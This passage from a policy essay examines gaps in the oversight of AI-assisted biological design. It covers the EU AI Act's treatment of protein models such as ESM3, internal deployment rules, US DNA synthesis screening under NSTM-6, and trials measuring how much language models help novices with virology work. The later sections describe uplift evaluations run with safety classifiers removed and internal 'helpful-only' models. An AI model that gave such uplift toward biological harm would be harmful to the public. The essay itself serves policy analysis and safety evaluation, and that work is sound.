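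There are good arguments on the other side, some of which Wernick and Meding set out. Academic publication is not commercial in the ordinary sense, and under the Commission's guide to product rules, it matters how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Article 2(6) also exempts a type of model rather than a type of act, so a model made only for science might remain exempt after publication. But it is hard to argue that a model's sole purpose is science when anyone can download it for any purpose. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to state that a published model is for research only and to require users to agree. Such terms may limit the university's liability, but they would do little to stop someone who intended harm.

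For a protein model, this dispute may make no practical difference. Most of the Act's duties concern prohibited practices, general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as medical devices or software for hiring. A model that only designs proteins doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. If it belongs to none, the university would have few or no duties even after losing the exemption.

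The third case is a company that uses a general model for its own drug research. If it buys access to a model already on sale, the developer has the main duties and the drug company takes on few, because drug discovery is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the company built the model itself and hasn't released it, the exemption in Article 2(6) probably doesn't apply, since a general model was not "specifically developed" for science. Pistillo leaves open the possibility that a system the company built purely for scientific work might be exempt even if it runs on a general model, because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" models.

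Recital 97 may offer another exemption. Under it, the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used its model to invent a medicine for sale would struggle to argue that this work wasn't essential. It would have a better argument if it used the model to study basic biology, even though the results might lead to a medicine years later.

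### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other systems. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give more concrete criteria. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs during training.

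The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). At least 201 models meet even the higher threshold, and another 126 might, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The guidelines require a model to generate language because language lets it communicate, store knowledge and reason, which the Commission considers a wider range of abilities than any other output provides. The Commission's examples of excluded models include those trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems. The criterion is only indicative, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission accepts that it will always have to assess individual cases.

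Developers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mainly to keep documentation and share information. They must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons only if their model also poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

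When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act. These include biological sequences as a type of input or output, so lawmakers evidently had biology in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the rules on systemic risk can't apply to a biological model that doesn't meet that definition, however dangerous it may be.

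### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, the models predict the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and researchers can download it free. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's service, which filters for safety.

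In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) ask first whether the AI Act should cover these models, then whether it does. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They did no experiments and describe their ratings as subjective, so their case for regulation is weaker than their legal analysis, which does not depend on it.

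ESM3 clearly meets the part of the Act's definition of a general-purpose model that concerns integration into other systems, because other software can use its predictions to rank or screen proteins. It is less clear whether the model is general enough. Recital 98 suggests that it is, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data, as significantly general. Recital 99 suggests otherwise, because its examples involve text, audio, images and video. The Act doesn't specify whether performing many different tasks within protein science is enough.

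Under the guidelines, ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model. By Qureshi and colleagues' figures, even the smallest version exceeds the training-compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP about tenfold. But ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines mention speech as a way of generating language, which suggests that the Commission meant human language. ESM3 also resembles the models of physical systems that the guidelines exclude.

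The Commission could still designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, even though it is below the 10²⁵ threshold, by citing its work with biological sequences and its advanced abilities. It would first have to classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model, contrary to the natural reading of its own guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 meaningfully, and they would prefer the Commission to both revise the guidelines and use its power to designate.

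The training compute that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version, 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is probably wrong. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives about the same figure for the largest version. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. By that rule, the smallest version would need about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to go once through the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report. It would need about 165 passes to reach their figure, while the largest version would need only two or three.

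If so, the free version fails the Commission's compute test as well as its language test. If proteins counted as language, the definition would then cover the largest version, which people can use only through the company's filtered service, but not the free one, which anyone can run on their own computer.

### Two ways to include biological models

Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, proposes two readings of the guidelines that would cover models such as ESM3-large. The first treats protein or DNA sequences as language. The guidelines require a model to "generate language" without specifying human language, and they mention "natural language" only in a list of examples. Amino acids do combine in patterns, somewhat as words do. But the Commission chose language because people use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, and a protein model cannot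 do general language tasks such as summarising a contract.

The second reading relies on paragraph 20 of the guidelines, under which a model that fails the usual criterion can "exceptionally" count as general-purpose if it is general enough in practice. Hopkins argues that ESM3-large stores broad biological knowledge and reasons across the sequence, structure and function of proteins. This reading is more promising because it doesn't require an unusual meaning of "language" and could also cover models below the compute threshold.

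Hopkins also argues that biological models are general because they work well in combination, with the output of one becoming the input of another. By that reasoning, weather models would also be general, since their forecasts feed into many other programs, but the guidelines exclude them. The stronger argument is that a single biological model can perform a range of tasks, though the Commission would still have to accept that a model can be general within one science.

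Even if the Commission accepted either reading, ESM3-large would have only the lighter duties, because its training compute is about a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. EvolutionaryScale would have to assess the danger of misuse only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. Hopkins would prefer clear guidance for all biological models, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and miss models that nobody brought to the Commission's attention. She expects the burden on science to be small, because only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties. But if Wernick and Meding are right about publication, the research exemption may protect less academic work than she assumes.

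### Changes to the European rules in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay does not extend these duties to biological models, which are not usually high-risk systems under the Act.

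The Commission also planned new guidance for 2026 on transparency, incident reporting and classifying high-risk systems. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders wanted more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. This detail matters particularly to drug developers because much of their pre-clinical work could count as either scientific or product-oriented.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. EvolutionaryScale introduced ESM3 in 2024, so even if the Commission classified it as a general-purpose model now, the company would probably not have to comply until August 2027.

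### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed three months later, takes a nearly identical approach.

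These laws do not cover today's specialised biological models. ESM3-large would have needed about 100 times as much training compute to reach California's threshold. Even a protein model trained with that much compute might not be covered, because its training data and uses would be too narrow.

Training compute is a reasonable first guide to the ability of general models, but a worse guide to the danger of biological ones, because a specialised model can become very good at one task with far less training than a chatbot that must also write code and answer legal questions. High compute thresholds keep the regulatory burden off universities and small companies, and lowering them enough to include ESM3 would also bring in many ordinary language models. A law aimed at biological models would probably need to use a model's training data or abilities as the criterion instead.

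The state laws are more relevant to research with large general-purpose models because they apply to some uses before release, which product laws usually do not.

### Models that companies use only internally

When a company uses its own AI model only within the organisation, researchers call it internal deployment. This period before release can be long enough to do a lot of research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

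Employees may also have access to model versions that the public never gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. These models can be valuable for safety research and for scientific work that ordinary safeguards would block, but they have fewer protections if an employee makes a mistake or intends harm.

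The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment, but Pistillo argues that it usually does. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a developer could do this by giving an internal tool to staff in its Paris office. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own general-purpose model into a system in service also places that model on the market. This would cover most internal models, because a model needs software, tools and permissions before it can do much useful work.

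On this reading, the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when internal use begins, not at public release. Article 2(6) would still exempt an internal model that the company built and used only for science, but not a general model that its staff used for research and other work. The Act might also apply to a system in California if employees in the EU used its results.

It is plausible but not certain that the Act excludes general-purpose models used only within the company that developed them. Its scope clause covers these models only when someone places them on the market, which ordinarily means offering them to others. The exception in Recital 97 for purely internal processes would make little sense if all internal use counted as placing a model on the market. However, the Commission's guidelines give use in internal processes as an example of doing so. A court might therefore have to decide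 how essential the internal work was to the company's products.

Kwon and Casper compare the European rules with the two state laws and with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill introduced in September 2025.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, once a model is part of a system in use | A general description of the developer's safety process, and serious incidents; detailed model reports depend on placing the model on the market |
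| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers with a connection to the state | Similar summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Federal AIREA bill | In part: developers would have to provide information, but the ban on deployment applies only to outside release | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

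They find three gaps in these rules. The first is that it is unclear what the rules cover. California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model that a few scientists try for a week may be an experiment, and one that runs a company's whole drug programme is surely in extensive use. Many projects will move gradually from one to the other without anyone formally deciding to deploy the model.

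The second gap is that assessments happen at fixed times, or when the developer thinks something important has changed, while an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, train it on laboratory data in February and connect it to new equipment in March. Each change could seem minor even if together they made the model much more capable. The European code of practice partly addresses this by naming access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a report. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 gained internet access and data-analysis tools partway through, and a change like that could require reassessing the model. But the developer would still decide whether the change was important enough.

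The third gap is that regulators can't easily find out which internal models exist. The public can test a released chatbot, and journalists and competitors will report its faults, but an internal model gets no such scrutiny. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register would list the large developers but not the models they use internally. The quarterly summaries in both states provide more information, but they give the company's conclusions rather than the test data.

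If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, the European gap may be smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. An internal model that legally counts as placed on the market could require a detailed report even if the public has never used it. For that to happen, the Commission would need to adopt that interpretation and then learn that the model existed.

Incident reports can reveal some internal problems. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of EU enforcement. But a company that used an unreleased model to design proteins without an accident or security breach would have no incident to report. In California or New York, the work might appear in a confidential summary if the company judged that it added to catastrophic risk. Neither state's law requires an outside biologist to check that judgement.

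## DNA synthesis screening: the check between a digital design and physical material

AI laws mostly do not regulate specialised biological models, and the July 2026 research policy does not prohibit designing a pathogen on a computer. Many specialists accept these gaps because a biological design is only information until someone makes it, and making it usually requires synthetic DNA or RNA. Most laboratories buy this material from companies, which can check orders before shipping them, a process called nucleic acid synthesis screening.

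The idea of screening DNA orders dates from the early 2000s. In 2002, scientists in New York State made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially supplied DNA, with no live virus to start from. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), biologists had expected this to work, but it changed the policy debate. A rule about who may hold a pathogen offers less protection if people can build one. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended concentrating on the point at which customers order synthetic DNA from suppliers.

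Researchers still consider DNA synthesis screening the key chokepoint for preventing misuse, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. It has several advantages over reviewing designs. Screening applies the same way whether a biologist, a chatbot or a protein model produced the sequence, and wherever the model's developer is based. It adds no work for the many designs that nobody makes. A government could also realistically find and inspect a few hundred DNA suppliers, but not everyone who has downloaded a model.

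### What suppliers check

Suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence, and any protein it would encode, with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, a human expert reviews each worrying match and can accept the order, refuse it or ask for further checks on the customer. Many matching orders are legitimate, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need genetic material from dangerous pathogens.

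To check a customer, the supplier asks for an institution, a shipping address and contact details, and compares names with government lists. It looks for signs that the buyer or the purpose may not be genuine. If the order includes a regulated sequence, the supplier also asks about the intended use and verifies the customer independently. Since 2010, US guidance has been for suppliers to contact the FBI if doubts remain.

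As the price of DNA fell, each order brought in less money to pay for expert review. Some companies also worried about revealing customers' designs, which can be trade secrets. Software has eased both problems. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from using the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists other free tools that small suppliers can use instead of developing their own.

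### From voluntary guidance to NSTM-6

The US government left its 2010 guidance voluntary, partly because officials could update guidance more easily than a law as the science changed. By 2015, voluntary compliance was widespread. In a report that year, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, pointed out that federally funded researchers bought a very large share of the country's double-stranded DNA. It argued that if the government made these researchers use suppliers that screened, suppliers would have a strong incentive to screen.

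The Biden administration adopted this approach in April 2024. Its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening made buying from compliant suppliers a condition of federal life-sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The first requirements were due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump's executive order on biological research required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, leaving it unclear which standards applied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

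The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes, and Rutgers had earlier explained the 2024 requirements to its researchers.

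| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It publicly attests that it complies | It uses a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and meets the other duties |
| Shortest order it must screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Rules covered their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
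| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The biggest change is that an outside body, NIST, will test companies' screening. It will run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers, write the standards, verify the screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

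A threshold of 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, is short compared with a typical gene. A lower threshold brings more orders under scrutiny but produces more false alarms. When officials drafted the 2010 guidance, critics called their proposed threshold of 200 arbitrary, and the officials agreed. In a later consultation, most respondents favoured a threshold between 40 and 50.

The 2010 guidance had already recommended keeping records for eight years, because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under a law against possessing certain biological agents without a peaceful purpose. The records should therefore still exist if an investigation begins years after a sale.

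An institution that violates NSTM-6 faces much the same penalties as under the July research policy, including the loss of federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's purchase can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

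The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Until then, screening in the United States remains mostly voluntary. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so a budget cut could weaken the verification that the rest of the policy depends on.

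### Buyers and developers outside the policy

NSTM-6 binds suppliers only indirectly. A supplier may decline to seek certification, but it then loses federally funded customers. Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal life-sciences money may buy from anyone. Under the policy, agencies should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for this. In NTI's reading, even a supplier that serves both kinds of customer does not have to screen the private ones. Many such suppliers will probably screen everyone anyway, since running two systems would be awkward.

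The amount of private work this leaves out is hard to estimate. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The private share of DNA orders could be quite different, because pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers and much of what they order is unrelated to pathogens. Neither figure would measure the risk of an attack, because an attacker would be unlikely to use federal funding to buy DNA.

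Some laws do apply to private orders. The select agent rules cover DNA that can directly produce certain listed viruses or encode certain toxins, so a company needs authorisation to make it. A 2004 law makes unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. These laws give suppliers a reason to know what they are making, but they cover few sequences and do not require general screening.

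NSTM-6 also largely leaves out developers of biological AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places compliance duties on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on those who develop design tools or the AI models behind them. A supplier will therefore usually see a finished sequence without learning which model produced it or what the user asked the model to do, and the model's developer may never learn if the supplier refused to make the sequence.

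### Two bills in Congress

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would extend screening to private orders by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

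Neither bill had passed by mid-November. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them, aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as familiar ones.

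Industry support improves the chances of a law requiring screening. An open letter in June called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life-sciences researchers, national security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service adds that AI companies and some members of the gene synthesis consortium took part. Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in such a law because they now compete with firms that avoid the expense. Mehta and Hopkins also see a danger that large suppliers could shape the rules in their own favor. To protect smaller firms, they suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services.

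A law would also be more durable. A future president could revise or withdraw NSTM-6, and the policy already calls for a review at least every four years. The 2024 framework became uncertain about a year after its release.

### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The requirement would apply to all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, whoever pays for the research. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions, and manufacturers would have to build screening into benchtop machines (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If the requirement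 is adopted as proposed, European law will cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out.

Britain published guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It covers sequences, customers, suspicious orders and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. Britain is usually stricter than the United States, since it regulates laboratory work with modified microorganisms by law. On DNA purchases it is less strict, because it has no rule comparable to NSTM-6 governing where publicly funded researchers buy their DNA.

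New Zealand's government included mandatory screening in a broader gene technology bill, which has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two of its large suppliers, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen orders.

American rules can influence foreign suppliers because US customers buy around 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that domestic US requirements could reduce risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to keep selling in the US. Achieving this would take a law covering the whole American market. Foreign suppliers need to comply with NSTM-6 only to sell to the federally funded part of that market.

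### Can screening stand in for earlier oversight?

Later screening can justify governments leaving biological design unregulated only if nearly every DNA supplier screens its orders and the screening recognises dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because the largest companies tend to screen and some suppliers may do so without announcing it.

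In Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio argue that policies should make it hard for would-be attackers to find out which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met these ambitious targets, some would still not screen and some would miss dangerous orders.

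Companies that screen orders do not always stop the ones they should question. In a test described by Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped worrying material to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. NSTM-6 addresses this weakness fairly directly, through NIST's adversarial tests and compulsory customer verification, but it will be at least a year before anyone can tell whether suppliers do better.

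Dangerous sequences may also become harder to recognise. Researchers have found that screening software has more difficulty recognising some proteins redesigned by AI, and major suppliers improved their tools in response. This is encouraging because it shows that suppliers can correct a weakness once researchers report it. But defenders have to find each weakness first, and performance still varies between tools.

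Supporters of screening reply that software should check what a sequence is likely to do as well as what it resembles. The research consortium EBRC (2025) asked the government to expand its definition of a sequence of concern beyond lists of regulated organisms, so that it also reflects the hazard of the sequence itself. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that analysts want the same addition to S. 3741, since a new AI-designed agent might not match anything on a list. Definitions based on resemblance can also be too broad. The 2004 smallpox law covers any virus that shares more than 85% of the smallpox sequence, which arguably includes the harmless relative used as a vaccine.

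Predicting function is difficult, however. In 2010, a National Academies study concluded that scientists could not yet tell from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Methods have improved since, and Mehta and Hopkins consider NIST's benchmarks for measuring what screening tools can detect mature enough to support broader requirements. But Gigi Gronvall objects to reviewing designs on the grounds that their performance is nearly impossible to predict, and if she is right, a supplier's software can't reliably predict it either.

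A regulator needs good evidence that a project is dangerous before blocking it, but a DNA supplier needs only enough suspicion to ask the customer some questions, which a legitimate customer can usually answer. Function-based screening could therefore be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, provided that false alarms do not overwhelm the experts who review them or delay too much ordinary research.

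Suppliers also check their customers. In principle, this works even for a sequence nobody has seen before, because a supplier can verify an institution without understanding the design. But suppliers have usually investigated a customer closely only after the screening software flagged the sequence, so an order the software misses may get no more than a basic identity check. Zakaria and colleagues point out that the criteria for a legitimate customer are also often vague. Requiring thorough verification of every customer would make this check less dependent on the software, but would make ordering somewhat harder for small companies and researchers without a well-known institution behind them.

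Better software and stricter customer checks together make a good case against reviewing every biological design in advance. Most designs are harmless or never leave the computer, and the money spent reviewing them would probably do more good if it brought another few hundred suppliers into screening. The case is weaker for the few models or designs that could enable something both very dangerous and unlike any known threat. Screening is most likely to miss orders for these, and once such a design is public, suppliers everywhere must keep catching orders for it indefinitely.

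Some dangers never involve an order for synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter genetic material without synthesising it from scratch, and that NSTM-6 applies only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to trade in or buy back older ones but does not require it. Toxic chemicals contain no DNA, so screening does not apply to them. Zakaria and colleagues treat screening as one of several imperfect layers of protection, along with the governance of AI design tools.

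Screening is also not meant to judge whether an experiment is wise. Suppose a respected private company uses AI to design a more transmissible version of an animal virus, for what it sincerely believes is vaccine research. The software flags the order, and the supplier confirms that the company is real, has a suitable laboratory and needs the DNA for its stated purpose. The supplier can then ship the order, even if the company's containment is poor and no outside biologist has considered whether the work is worth the risk.

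## Whether the gap raises biological risk

If late checks such as DNA screening worked well, it would matter little that nobody outside a laboratory reviews what AI helps to design there. It would also matter little if AI gave people nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The argument that the gap is dangerous, and that governments should close it, therefore needs four premises:

1. AI materially helps someone do harmful biology.
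2. The help comes at a stage that nobody outside the organisation reviews.
3. Later checks would not stop the harm.
4. Earlier oversight would reduce it.

A person could accept the first three claims, and so agree that the gap adds to biological risk, but still oppose earlier review because it wouldn't work or would cost too much. The evidence differs for novices, trained scientists and states, who start with different skills and face different checks.

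### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do the physical lab work.

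In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used is a common tool in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and training in safety and in using AI, but no instruction in biology. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

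AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

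The participants' behaviour suggests why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

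The trial is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage. A real attempt would also be harder, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. However, developers have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

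Some specialists think such trials understate the danger. According to an analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people have exaggerated the difficulty of hands-on work, and current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. The trial slightly supports this view, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. But it also suggests that the internet was already enough for many people to do this task.

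### Planning, and newer models

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, in some cases with up to 13 hours to solve them. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right a little more than three times as often. The study's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is larger because it is a ratio of odds.

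Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a set of virology questions, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and just ten novices did all the written and multiple-choice work. AI made no significant difference on a virology design task for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that AI helps partly by finding the right information. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

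Studies of earlier models found less benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which AI did not make attack plans significantly more viable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a later trial in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, uplift in Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

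The upward trend continued in 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that people using the company's Mythos Preview model wrote virology protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, another summary, reports that in a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model's help.

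These trials measured plans, and a plan that seems sound can still fail in the lab. They also differ in what they compare. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. Such a trial estimates how much risk one more release adds, but two models could perform equally even if both were far more useful than the internet.

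In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged in September 2026, based on tests like these, that the model could help people with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed for new ones. It acknowledged some uncertainty. The conclusion about new weapons depends on how Anthropic defines its threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

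*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also questions the evidence behind the judgment, objecting that some of the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic did not ask any third party to verify its conclusion. But a developer has commercial reasons to play down its own product's dangers, so Anthropic's admission that the models may give significant uplift deserves some weight.

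### Trained scientists and states

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online essay about the trial, argues that AI will help experts before beginners, and that its help to experts matters more for the worst risks. A trained biologist can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, and already has the manual skills that the novices lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with an AI system called CRISPR-GPT. It predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, since they already know the basics of their field. But far fewer people have such training, and very few of them want to cause harm.

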